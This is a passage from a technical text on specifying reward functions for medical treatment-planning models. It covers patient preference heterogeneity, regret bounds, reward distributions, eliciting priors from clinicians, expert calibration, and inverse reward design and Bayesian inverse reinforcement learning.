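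Some patients refuse to trade a higher risk of death for any benefit. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* (Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2025) asked 176 myeloma patients to choose between pairs of hypothetical first treatments. CAR-T, which uses engineered immune cells, can give a long period without further treatment but carries serious risks in the first few months. The researchers estimated that 65% of the patients traded risks against benefits. To gain two more years without a relapse, these patients would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from the treatment, if it limited daily life only slightly and carried no risk of hospitalisation for severe complications. Another 28% would accept no increase in the risk of death, whatever the benefit. The remaining 7% gave answers that revealed nothing about their preferences.

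The 28% figure is uncertain. In their final model, Sutphin and colleagues assumed that one group of patients cared only about the risk of death. An earlier version, which left the groups unconstrained, put 53% of patients in a group with no significant preference about anything else. Yet only 10 of the 176 patients chose the option with the lower risk of death in all eight questions, and some may have done so to save effort. The study is still good evidence that patients differ widely. A linear reward can reproduce an outright refusal only if its coefficient on death from treatment is very large, and that coefficient would be quite wrong for the patients who accept an 8% risk.

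HIV patients also disagree about the burden of treatment itself. For *U.S. patient preferences for long‐acting HIV treatment*, Graham, Barthold and colleagues (2023) gave 700 patients 17 hypothetical choices each. Each choice was between keeping their daily pills and switching to one of two long-acting treatments, such as an injection or an implant. Of the 700 patients, 319 never chose the pills, and the rest chose them about ten times each on average. The overall average of 5.4 times therefore describes few of the patients.

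Patients at the two study sites also differed, with those in Atlanta keeping their pills 6.3 times on average, compared with 4.6 in and around Seattle. Part of that gap may come from where people took the survey, because most Atlanta patients answered in a clinic and most Seattle patients at home. Still, a designer who estimated coefficients in one city would have reason to check them before using them in the other.

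Uncertainty about patients' preferences can affect a treatment ranking more than uncertainty about the drugs. In *Patient preferences and HIV drugs* (2014), Broekhuizen, Ijzerman and colleagues compared eight HIV drug combinations using trial results and the preferences of 147 patients, both represented as probability distributions. The top-ranked combination had a 49% chance of losing first place, which fell to 12% when they ignored the uncertainty in preferences. The result shows that the trial data alone did little to determine the ranking, although uncertainty about preferences is not quite the same as variation between patients.

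Clinicians who set the coefficients may consistently give too little weight to health benefits relative to side effects. The systematic review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* found that, across the studies it covered, patients valued health benefits more than physicians did and were willing to accept a higher risk of side effects. The gap varied from study to study, so applying the same correction to every doctor's coefficients would not fix it.

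### Patients respond differently

To isolate differences in response, a researcher has to keep the reward the same and change only the patient. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) did this for sepsis by using intensive care records to build a separate simulator for each of 770 patients. Each simulator combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network that corrects them. They trained all the policies on the same reward, which favoured a low SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) and penalised vasopressor use.

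Wang and colleagues divided the patients into seven cohorts of 110. Within each cohort, they formed ten clusters of patients whose simulators predicted one another well, and held back one patient per cluster for testing. For each of the 70 test patients, they compared three policies on the patient's own simulator. The individual policy learned from that same simulator, the cluster policy from a model of ten similar patients, and the population policy from a model of 100 patients in the cohort. The table shows the results for decisions made at fixed intervals; a lower SOFA score is better.

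| Policy | Average SOFA over the whole course | SOFA at 96 hours | Patients who ended better than under the population policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 6.41 | 5.63 | 91% |
| Cluster | 7.23 | 6.61 | 71% |
| Population | 7.96 | 7.34 | – |

The order stayed the same when the policies could also choose how long to wait between decisions. Grouping similar patients achieved about 43% of the improvement in the final score, but 20 of the 70 patients did no better under their cluster's policy than under the population's. Differences in coefficients cannot explain these gaps, because every policy used the same ones.

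The individual policy is an upper limit that no hospital could reach, because Wang and colleagues fitted each simulator to the patient's full recorded course, which a doctor doesn't have at the start of treatment. They also trained and tested the individual policy on the same simulator, so some of its advantage may come from exploiting that simulator's errors. They trained each policy only once.

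Other benchmark results were less consistent. When the software learned from fixed records from the simulators of ten test patients and their clusters, one algorithm gained as much from cluster training as from individual training, another gained almost nothing until training was fully individual, and a third did worse with the cluster policy than with the population policy. In a separate test on ten patients with acute low blood pressure, individual policies with fixed timing raised the average share of time at a safe pressure from 53% to 78%, but only half of the patients did better than under the population policy.

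### Regret and its bound

Regret is the difference in return between the best policy for a patient and the policy actually used, with both returns calculated from that patient's own coefficients. Siriruchatanon (2021) measures loss this way in *Decision-Analytic Models for Treatment Optimization in the Presence of Patient Heterogeneity*, scoring both policies with the patient's true weight even though the planner does not know it. The designer's coefficients influence which policy the patient gets, but not how that policy is scored.

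Let w now stand for the patient's whole list of coefficients and ŵ for the designer's. Let π* be the best policy for w and π̂ the best policy for ŵ. Then:

regret = w · μ(π*) − w · μ(π̂) = (μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) · w

Because π̂ is best for the designer's coefficients, π* cannot score higher by those coefficients:

(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) · ŵ ≤ 0

Subtracting a number that is zero or negative can only raise the regret or leave it unchanged, which gives the bound:

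regret ≤ (μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) · (w − ŵ)

For each feature, the bound multiplies the difference between what the two policies deliver by the difference between how much the patient and the designer value it. The bound is small when, for every feature, at least one of these differences is small. For example, if both policies use the same number of injections, a patient who hates injections loses nothing when the designer ignores them. The bound is large when the patient and the designer disagree about a feature on which the policies differ a lot. This is more likely in long treatments because feature totals add up over the years.

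The derivation assumes that the feature totals are correct for this patient, so it covers only differences in values. Protecting against errors in the transition model is a separate problem.

The three regimens illustrate the bound. Suppose that 30% of patients have w = 0.3, 40% have w = 0.5 and 30% have w = 0.8. The table gives each group's return under each regimen, with the group's best regimen in bold.

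| Patient's w | Share of patients | Aggressive | Moderate | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | −2.6 | −0.7 | **0.2** |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.0 | **1.5** | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 30% | **6.4** | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Average | | 1.54 | **1.83** | 1.12 |

A designer who sets w = 0.7 gives everyone the aggressive regimen. Patients with w = 0.8 lose nothing, even though 0.7 is wrong for them too. Patients with w = 0.5 lose 0.5. Patients with w = 0.3 get a return of −2.6 instead of the 0.2 they would have got from the gentle regimen, so their regret is 2.8. By their own coefficients, they would be better off with no treatment, which has a return of zero.

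For this last group, the coefficients on benefit and harm are each off by 0.4, and the two regimens differ by 7 points on both totals. The bound is therefore 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.6, twice the actual regret. It exceeds the regret by 4.6 − 1.8 = 2.8, which is how much lower the gentle regimen scores under the designer's coefficients. The bound is closest to the actual regret when the designer's coefficients barely favor the chosen policy.

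### How a good average hides a badly served minority

A designer might try to be fair by setting w to the population mean, which is 0.53 here and selects the moderate regimen. That regimen is best for the middle group but not for the other 60% of patients. Those with w = 0.3 have a regret of 0.9, and those with w = 0.8 have a regret of 1.6.

The return is linear in the coefficients, so a policy's average return across patients equals its return at the average coefficients. Optimizing for the average coefficients therefore gives the single regimen with the highest average return, 1.83. Giving each group its own best regimen would raise the average to 2.58.

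The average return shows little about which patients bear the loss. Under the aggressive regimen, the large return for patients with w = 0.8 offsets a negative return for the 30% with w = 0.3. The average is 1.54, only 0.29 below that of the moderate regimen, so a designer who looked only at averages might consider the two regimens nearly equal. Reporting regret for each group would reveal the loss to patients with w = 0.3.

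Even the "average patient" depends on a hidden choice of scale. A patient's best treatment depends only on the ratios between their coefficients, but the overall size of those coefficients determines how much the patient counts in an average. The example makes each patient's coefficients on benefit and harm add up to 1. If the designer instead sets everyone's harm coefficient to 1, the three groups' benefit coefficients become about 0.43, 1 and 4, with a mean of 1.73. The aggressive regimen now scores higher, at 9.3 to 8.1, although no patient's preferences have changed. Studies of individual trade-offs cannot settle which scale is right, because they measure how each person compares outcomes, not how one person's gain compares with another's loss. The comparison between the regrets of 0.9 and 1.6 also depends on the choice of scale.

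Differences in how patients respond to treatment make averaging even less reliable. In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (2012), Chen and Bowling simulated a day of insulin dosing, with a dose at each of three meals. They drew more than 10,000 versions of the model, varying the rewards and the patient's sensitivity to insulin. The policy that was best for the mean model did badly across these versions. A policy optimized for average return over the versions themselves did better almost everywhere.

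Planning with averaged coefficients gives the policy with the best average return, but planning with averaged transition probabilities may not, because probabilities multiply over successive steps and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Chen and Bowling warn that even the policy with the best average return may still leave "a substantial minority of patients" with poor outcomes. Maximising an average treats a loss to one patient as fully offset by an equal gain to another.

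### When small errors matter

Defenders of fixed coefficients can argue that small errors rarely change anything, and this is correct within a region where the best policy stays the same. In the example, moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 affects no patient. Siriruchatanon proves more generally that, for a finite set of candidate weights, the best achievable return is a piecewise linear function of w, with each segment belonging to one policy.

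Siriruchatanon's simulations also support the reply. They use a small invented disease model with ten periods and a reward of at most 0.9 per period. The software estimates a patient's w from how the patient ranks simulated courses of treatment. Over 50 combinations of patient and expert preferences, the estimates at the two ends of the remaining range were off by about 0.1 on average, and the resulting policies lowered the patient's return by only about 0.02. With fewer courses to rank, the error at the lower end doubled to 0.22 and the loss in return grew about eightfold to 0.17, as one would expect if larger errors more often cross into a region where a different policy is best.

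Near the boundary between two regimens, a small difference in coefficients can change which one a patient gets. Suppose a patient has w = 0.42 and the designer uses 0.44. The patient gets the moderate regimen instead of the gentle one, which raises the harm total from 1 to 4. The regret is only 0.06, because the extra benefit almost makes up for the extra harm. A patient whose coefficients are close to the designer's never loses much as measured by the reward.

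Patients whose coefficients are far from the designer's have more to lose when a small change in the designer's coefficient changes the recommendation. If the designer moves from w = 0.56 to 0.58, the recommendation for everyone changes from moderate to aggressive. For patients with w = 0.3, return falls from −0.7 to −2.6 and regret rises from 0.9 to 2.8. The designer would consider the two regimens almost equally good and might choose between them by rounding w.

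With fixed coefficients, the error is sizeable for many patients. In Postmus and colleagues' survey, a quarter of patients gave cancer control a weight of 0.39 or less and another quarter gave it 0.74 or more. Any single weight would therefore differ by at least 0.17 from the weights given by at least a quarter of the patients.

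## Stating clinical judgement as a probability distribution over rewards

If no single weight suits everybody, a designer can state how likely different weights are and plan with all of them. Suppose a cancer specialist gives a median of 0.55 for w, the weight on tumour control, which leaves 0.45 for avoiding side effects. She also sees a 10% chance that w is below 0.36. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, 10% of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the standard deviation is (0.55 − 0.36)/1.28, or about 0.15. This curve over w is a reward distribution.

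Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, make the general case for treating the value a person puts on an outcome as a random variable, as decision theory already does with uncertain events. In an MDP, only the coefficients w become random, so each policy's return w · μ(π) varies with w.

For the three invented regimens in the previous section, the specialist's curve gives these returns:

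| Regimen | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.90 | 2.70 |
| Moderate | 2.05 | 1.65 |
| Gentle | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The aggressive and moderate regimens have similar averages, but the return of the aggressive one depends much more on whether 0.55 is right.

### Three readings of the same curve

The curve can represent uncertainty about one correct weight, variation between patients or disagreement between clinicians, and the 10% means something different in each case.

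| Reading | What "10% below 0.36" means | What could narrow the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | There is a 10% chance that the correct weight, which applies to every patient, is below 0.36 | Better evidence about the correct weight |
| Variation | One patient in ten has a weight below 0.36 | Asking the patient, which settles that patient's weight only |
| Disagreement | One clinician in ten would set the weight below 0.36 | Discussion, if the clinicians can persuade one another |

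Suppose a policy serves patients badly whenever w is below 0.36, and a hospital uses it for 1,000 people. Under the uncertainty reading, there is a 90% chance that it serves nobody badly and a 10% chance that it serves all 1,000 badly. Under the variation reading, it serves about 100 of them badly for certain. The expected number of badly served patients is the same under both readings, but a hospital could reasonably accept one and reject the other. Under the disagreement reading, the curve cannot be used to estimate this number until somebody decides whose weight counts.

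Clinicians can easily confuse the readings. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* that experts drawing on their own experience may report how much patients vary when asked how unsure they are about an average. Anyone questioning a specialist must therefore tell her whether to consider the right weight for a treatment guideline or for a patient picked at random.

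### Chance in the outcome is a separate risk

A patient who knows her own coefficients exactly still doesn't know how her treatment will turn out. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017) study this risk in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*. They keep the reward function fixed and look at how the total reward varies by chance between courses of illness. Their method maximises a chosen quantile τ of that total, whereas an ordinary MDP maximises its average. For τ = 0.2, the best policy maximises the total that a patient has an 80% chance of reaching.

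The medical example is about when women with HIV in the United States should start antiretroviral drugs. Every six months, a woman either starts treatment for life or waits. The state contains her age, her time on treatment and her CD4 count, a measure of immune strength. The reward is in QALYs. Treatment lowers the risk of illness and death from HIV, but in this model it also raises the risk of heart disease.

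Li and colleagues solved the model for τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Under the computed policies, a risk-averse 60-year-old woman with a CD4 count of 200 should wait, while a less risk-averse woman of the same age and count should start treatment. The women have the same quality-of-life weights and medical prospects, but their advice differs because the first cares more about avoiding a bad result and the second cares more about the chance of a good one. The policies were unstable near the points where the advice switches, so individual recommendations there call for some caution.

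Outcome risk is the spread of Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) over possible courses of illness, with w fixed. Reward risk is the spread of w · μ(π) over possible values of w, after averaging over courses of illness. A policy with a 90% guarantee over rewards can therefore still result in an early death, even for a patient whose coefficients it suits perfectly.

In a large hospital, good and bad luck tend to even out over 1,000 patients, but an error in a reward coefficient shared by all of them does not, because it pushes every treatment decision in the same direction.

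### Choosing a form for the distribution

With several coefficients, a common choice is a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. It needs a list of means m and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coefficient varies and how the coefficients vary together. The return of any policy then also follows a normal curve:

mean return = m · μ(π)  variance of return = μ(π)ᵀ Σ μ(π)

A normal distribution requires little computation, but it is unbounded. This hardly matters for the specialist's weight, since only about 0.15% of the distribution lies outside the range from 0 to 1. It matters more for a small penalty. If a designer gives the coefficient on a blood-pressure drug a mean of −0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.002, 16% of the distribution lies above zero, where taking the pill counts as a benefit in itself.

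A single normal curve also has only one peak. Chajewska and Koller instead divide the population into groups and give each its own normal distribution. This would suit the myeloma patients in Sutphin and colleagues' survey, who seemed to split into traders and refusers. Chajewska and Koller worked on prenatal testing, where a full questionnaire covers 66 possible outcomes and people assess about ten an hour. With a distribution learned from earlier patients, the software can estimate a new patient's values from far fewer questions.

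The Dirichlet distribution is for weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Postmus, Pignatti and colleagues (2022), in *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds*, fitted one to the 560 myeloma patients in the survey described earlier. Its density is proportional to

w₁^(α₁−1) × w₂^(α₂−1) × w₃^(α₃−1)

where each α is a mean weight times a precision parameter. The fitted means were 0.53 for a year without progression, 0.15 for milder side effects and 0.33 for severe ones, with a precision of 4.33. A weight with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(precision + 1), so the weight on cancer control has a standard deviation of about 0.22.

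The fitting method affects that spread. Each patient's answers limited the ratios between the weights but did not determine them exactly. An older shortcut takes the centre of each patient's permitted region as that patient's true weights. In simulations by Postmus and colleagues, the shortcut overestimated the precision, so a planner using it would underestimate how much patients differ. Averaging over each patient's whole region removed much of this bias.

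A flat Dirichlet distribution over patients' weights can discard useful knowledge, though it may look like the neutral choice for a designer who knows nothing about those weights. In *Estimating the value of medical treatments to patients*, Broekhuizen, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2015) compared three hypothetical antidepressants and a placebo using weights based on a real patient panel. The top drug had a 27% chance of not ranking first, which rose to 61% with a flat distribution over the weights.

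The simplest form of distribution is a list of weight vectors, each with a probability. A list can represent a distribution of any shape, and a computer can score a policy under each vector in turn. The vectors might be draws from a fitted curve, answers from surveyed patients or a few typical cases. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) uses typical cases, on the grounds that most people's values often fall into a few groups whose sizes a researcher can estimate. A list is least reliable in the tails, where it has few vectors. In a survey of 100 patients, for example, only ten provide information about the worst-served 10%.

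### What correlation between coefficients expresses

Suppose a reward has positively correlated coefficients for nausea and fatigue. Under the variation reading, the correlation means that patients who mind nausea more than average usually mind fatigue more too. Under the uncertainty reading, it means that if the designer has underrated one side effect, she has probably underrated the other. She might believe this if both coefficients came from one doctor who tends to play down discomfort.

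Ignoring the correlation between coefficients can make a regimen look safer than it is. If each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.3, the return of a regimen that causes 10 units of nausea has a standard deviation of 3.0. For a regimen that causes 5 units each of nausea and fatigue, it is 2.1 if the coefficients are independent, because a patient who hates one side effect may not mind the other. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 2.8, so splitting the harm between two side effects reduces the risk only slightly.

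Requiring the weights to add up to 1 creates correlations between them, since raising one weight must lower the others. In the fitted myeloma distribution, the correlation between the weights on cancer control and severe side effects is about −0.75, and between the two kinds of side effect about −0.3. A Dirichlet distribution makes all such correlations negative, regardless of patients' preferences. A designer who believes that patients who dislike one side effect also tend to dislike another should instead put a multivariate normal distribution on unscaled coefficients, or use a list.

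Clinicians can't be expected to state a correlation directly, so Bojke and colleagues suggest asking them to estimate one quantity given a value of another. A facilitator could ask a doctor how her median for the fatigue coefficient would change if she learned that the nausea coefficient was one standard deviation above her median for it. If her median for fatigue rises by 0.8 of a standard deviation, the implied correlation is 0.8.

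### Asking a clinician, step by step

Few doctors have ever thought about a weight such as 0.55. Bojke and colleagues recommend asking about simple quantities that an expert could observe and working out complex parameters afterwards. For a reward coefficient, the nearest thing is a concrete trade-off. Suppose w covers the ranges in the myeloma survey: 50% to 90% for a year without progression and 20% to 80% for severe side effects. A facilitator can then ask how many extra percentage points of severe side effects a treatment may cause if it adds 10 points to the chance of a year without progression. The answer converts to a weight through

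acceptable extra risk = 10 × (w/40)/((1 − w)/60) = 15w/(1 − w)

For the specialist, a median of 0.55 corresponds to about 18 points of extra risk, and the 10% point of 0.36 to about 8 points. The formula always rises with w, so converting a quantile of w gives the same quantile of extra risk. The facilitator should ask for medians and other quantiles because this is not true of averages.

The order of the questions matters too. People who give a whole interval in one step tend to focus on a narrow set of possibilities, so guidance favours asking separately for a lower limit, an upper limit and a median. For example, in *Pain score distribution*, a facilitator interviewed experts one at a time about pain after two kinds of elbow surgery. Each expert reviewed the evidence, gave the lowest and highest plausible values, and then a median and quartiles. A second researcher fitted a curve with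 standard software and showed it to the expert.

Fitting a curve adds assumptions that the expert has not made. The specialist has described only the lower half of her curve, and the normal distribution assumes that the upper half is symmetric. This implies a 10% chance that w is above 0.74, meaning she would accept 43 or more points of extra side-effect risk for the same 10-point gain. She may find that absurd. If she instead gives a 10% chance to accepting 30 or more points, the matching weight is 0.67, and she needs a lopsided curve. *Health Opportunity Costs* handles lopsided answers by fitting two curves for each expert, one to the lower bound and most likely value and the other to the upper bound and most likely value, and then pooling them.

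If the specialist accepts 43 points and keeps the normal curve, the next step is to show her the treatments this distribution implies. The table describes the three invented regimens on the survey's ranges, with each point of benefit or harm equal to a tenth of its range.

| Regimen | A year without progression | Severe side effects | Best when w is | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
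| Aggressive | 90% | 68% | above 0.57 | 44% |
| Moderate | 78% | 44% | between 0.43 and 0.57 | 35% |
| Gentle | 62% | 26% | below 0.43 | 21% |

The moderate regimen is best at the specialist's median weight, but the aggressive one is more likely to be best. She may be comfortable with this, or she may think that a 21% chance of the gentle regimen being best is far too high, in which case she should revise her answers. Bojke and colleagues recommend giving experts feedback and a chance to change their distributions, and a doctor can judge treatments much more easily than the standard deviation of a weight. But she might adjust the curve until it supports the treatment she already prefers, so the facilitator should record her original answers and her reasons for changing them.

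### Combining several clinicians

Bojke and colleagues recommend at least five experts, interviewed individually, and a linear pool with equal weights. A linear pool averages the probabilities that the experts give to each value. Suppose a second specialist has a mean of 0.35 and the same standard deviation of 0.15. The pooled curve has a mean of 0.45, and its variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance between the means:

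0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325

The standard deviation is therefore 0.18. About 69% of the variance comes from the specialists' own uncertainty and 31% from disagreement between them. A designer should report the two parts separately, because the pooled curve alone does not distinguish them.

Averaging the specialists' quantiles instead would give a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15, as if they did not disagree. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calls averaging quantiles a common and rather severe mistake. In its example, one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which lies outside both.

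Another approach is to bring the experts together. *Dietary reference values for sodium* describes the Sheffield protocol, in which experts first write down private distributions and then agree on what an impartial expert would conclude after hearing everyone's reasons. This works well for a question of fact, but impartial experts might not agree on a trade-off between survival and nausea, and a consensus could hide a real difference in values. Bojke and colleagues prefer individual interviews partly because group pressure can remove variation that matters. In their experiments, people who revised their answers after seeing the group's were no more or less accurate than people who did not.

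The weights also depend on who gives them. In Broekhuizen and colleagues' depression example, patients gave an average weight of 0.46 to the chance that symptoms halve and 0.19 to the chance of recovery, while five clinical experts gave 0.01 and 0.69. A new drug had a 73% chance of ranking first under the patients' weights but was about level with an older drug under the experts' weights. Pooling more experts would have made the estimate of expert opinion more reliable, but no closer to what patients wanted.

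### Distributions from surveys

Surveys can supply a distribution over reward coefficients without asking anyone for a probability. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical treatments that differ in several ways, and researchers fit a statistical model to find the coefficients that best explain the choices. The estimated coefficients, their standard errors and the covariances between them are enough to specify a multivariate normal distribution. Researchers can also infer coefficients from real treatment decisions, although those decisions reflect more than preferences.

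Broekhuizen and colleagues used such an experiment when comparing eight HIV drug combinations. The criteria were the risks of treatment failure, an allergic-type reaction, bone damage and kidney damage, and whether any bone or kidney damage could be treated. They represented the patients' preferences with a multivariate normal distribution and the trial results with beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. They then drew repeatedly from both and ranked the combinations each time.

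The leading combination had an average utility of −0.4 (95% interval −1.3 to 0.5), and the runner-up had −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.7). The 49% chance that another combination ranks first is a better measure of how secure the ranking is than the overlap between these intervals, because each draw of preferences applies to all eight combinations and can move their utilities up or down together. If the normal distribution represents uncertainty about average preferences, 49% is the chance that the ranking has the wrong leader for the average patient. If it represents variation between patients, about half of them would be better off with another combination.

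Published standard errors usually describe only the uncertainty in the average quality-of-life weight, not how much weights differ between patients. *Cost-utility analysis of biologic disease-modifying antirheumatic drugs*, a Thai study, took its weights from interviews with 464 people with rheumatoid arthritis. For its uncertainty analysis, it drew 5,000 sets of inputs, using a beta distribution with the published mean and standard error for each weight. Surveying more patients shrinks the standard error but not the differences between patients. With a standard deviation of 0.22 among 560 myeloma patients, the standard error of the average weight is only about 0.01. A designer who used 0.01 as the spread between patients would get a distribution very close to a point estimate.

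Surveys of doctors can measure disagreement in the same way. *Differences in HIV cure clinical trial preferences* grouped French patients and physicians into profiles by their choices between possible HIV cure trials. People in different profiles mostly ranked four types of trial in a similar order but differed in how strongly they preferred one to another. Among the most experienced and reluctant physicians, preferences for three of the four types were statistically indistinguishable. A list of profiles, with the share of physicians in each, would represent these differences better than one bell curve.

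### Overconfident experts

An expert is well calibrated if her 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Most people's intervals are much too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that 90% intervals typically contain the true value about 50% of the time. Experts do better than laypeople, but their intervals are still too narrow. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic, 93 experts gave 75% intervals for four quantities. If they were well calibrated, an average of three of the four intervals would contain the outcome. The average was 1.82 for experts and 0.49 for lay participants.

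Cooke's classical model, a widely used method of expert elicitation, tests each expert on calibration questions, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. In an example from Colson and Cooke (2018), *Expert Elicitation*, an expert gives a 90% interval for each of ten questions. A calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more true values and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. Using a similar test, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, found only 133 of 516 experts statistically acceptable at the usual 5% level.

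However, passing the test is weak evidence that an expert is well calibrated. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) shows that the usual ten to twenty questions are too few to confirm good calibration, though they can reveal very poor calibration.

One remedy is to give more weight to experts who score well on calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues chose the weights using some of these questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted combinations beat equal weighting in 42 of 49 studies. This approach is difficult to apply to reward coefficients because nobody can look up the correct trade-off between tumour control and side effects. Colson and Cooke distinguish preferences from the quantities their method covers, and Bojke and colleagues doubt that useful performance scores can be obtained even for ordinary health care estimates.

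Reading the distribution as variation among patients offers a way around the problem, because surveys can measure what patients prefer. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues (2013) asked German doctors what they thought patients wanted, to compare their answers with patients' own. A similar comparison can test the specialist's curve. It puts the middle half of patients between 0.45 and 0.65, while the myeloma survey put them between 0.39 and 0.74. If she meant to describe those patients, her curve is much too narrow.

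Other remedies change how the questions are asked. Dharmarathne and colleagues describe a format in which experts give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate, and then state how confident they are that the true value lies between the limits. Psychological theory suggests that this produces better calibration than asking for limits at a fixed confidence level. Training may also help, although Bojke and colleagues found only weak evidence for it in health care.

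A designer can also widen the curve afterwards, but there is no obvious factor to use. If 90% intervals contain the truth half the time and errors follow a normal curve, the right standard deviation is 2.4 times the stated one. For the specialist that would be 0.36, which is too wide for a weight between 0 and 1, since even a flat distribution over that range has a standard deviation of 0.29. A milder correction treats her 10% chance of a weight below 0.36 as a 20% chance. The standard deviation becomes 0.23, close to the spread among the surveyed patients, and the probability that the gentle regimen is best rises from 21% to 30%. If the treatment depends on which curve is right, a designer can plan against several distributions at once.

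## Learning a reward distribution from designers, treatment records and comparisons

Asking experts for probabilities takes time, and their ranges are often too narrow. A designer can also infer the reward coefficients from what people have already done, such as the coefficients they set by hand, the treatments they gave or the patient histories they judged better or worse. Bayes' theorem turns this evidence, D, into a reward distribution:

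p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w)

The prior, p(w), describes the designer's beliefs about the coefficients before she sees the evidence, D, and could be the specialist's curve from the previous section. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that people would have produced this evidence if w were the true coefficients. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, p(w | D). The likelihood is an assumption about how people choose, and if it is wrong, more evidence can make the posterior narrower around the wrong coefficients.

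### The designer's own coefficients

A designer might set reward coefficients by hand, look at the treatments they produce for some typical patients, and adjust the coefficients until the treatments look right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the final coefficients as evidence about the reward she intended, rather than as its definition. In the paper's example, a robot drives through lava because its reward function leaves lava out.

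Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to pick coefficients that lead to good results, by the true reward, in the setting she had in mind. Let ŵ be the coefficients she picked and w the true ones:

P(ŵ | w) = exp(β w · μ(ŵ)) / Σᵥ exp(β w · μ(v))

Here μ(v) lists the feature totals for her typical patients under the policy that is best for coefficients v, and the sum covers every v she could have picked. A larger β means she makes fewer mistakes.

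Take the three invented regimens again. Suppose the designer can set the weight on benefit to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which select the gentle, moderate and aggressive regimens. She picks 0.5. If the three values were equally likely beforehand, the posterior is:

| True weight | Return: gentle | Return: moderate | Return: aggressive | Posterior if β = 1 | Posterior if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −2.6 | 28% | 1% |
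| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 45% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 28% | 1% |

If the true weight were 0.3 or 0.7, picking 0.5 would lose only 0.9 points. A designer with β = 1 often makes mistakes of that size, so her choice is weak evidence about the true weight. With β = 5, she rarely makes them. Nobody observes β, so whoever runs the calculation has to assume a value.

The method is most useful for patients unlike the ones the designer had in mind. Suppose the reward also has a coefficient k for kidney damage, but all the typical patients had healthy kidneys and no regimen harmed them. Kidney damage then adds zero to every return, so the likelihood doesn't depend on k, and k keeps its prior distribution. The uncertainty in k makes no difference to another patient with healthy kidneys. For a patient with kidney disease, in whom the aggressive regimen causes 4 units of damage, a standard deviation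 of 0.5 in k produces a standard deviation of 2 in the return. The same posterior over coefficients therefore gives this patient a wider distribution of returns, which a point estimate that left out kidney damage would not show.

Similarly, when two side effects always rise together in the typical patients, the designer's choice is evidence about their combined weight but not about how that weight is divided between them.

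Inverse reward design yields a full distribution, but only if the designer checked the treatments. Chen and Marrero took their coefficients from published studies, as many modellers do, so those numbers are poor evidence of which treatments they would have approved. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit, the calculation also requires a list of the rewards the designer could have chosen and the policy each would produce. This is easy for a small MDP but infeasible for software as slow to train as the givinostat planner. Kidney damage must also already be among the reward features, because the distribution covers only the coefficients of listed features.

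In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer set separate coefficients for each setting, then treat every set as evidence about one common reward. They ran user studies with a simple grid world and a robot motion-planning task. A treatment designer could set coefficients separately for a typical patient with healthy kidneys and one with kidney disease, which would narrow the distribution over k. However, she might choose different coefficients because the two patients want different things, and the method would then infer a common reward that doesn't exist.

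### Clinicians' decisions

Hospitals have far more treatment records than records of designers tuning reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded treatment decisions to infer a reward that would explain them. However, many rewards explain the same decisions, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every treatment optimal.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all these explanations and give each a probability. The usual likelihood assumes that a clinician in state s is more likely to choose an action the better it is:

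P(a | s, w) = exp(α Q(s, a; w)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b; w))

Q(s, a; w) is the expected return, under coefficients w, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This is the quantity in square brackets in the Bellman equation. A large α describes a clinician who nearly always picks the best action, and α = 0 describes one who picks at random. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded decisions gives the likelihood of the records. Doubling every coefficient doubles Q, so the likelihood stays the same if α is halved at the same time. The prior therefore has to fix the overall scale of the coefficients.

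The output is a full distribution over reward functions, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it can be calculated exactly only in a few special cases. Software usually draws a sample of reward functions instead, which gives a designer a list like the one described in the previous section. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) notes that researchers then often plan with only the mean or the most probable reward from the sample, which reduces the distribution to a point estimate.

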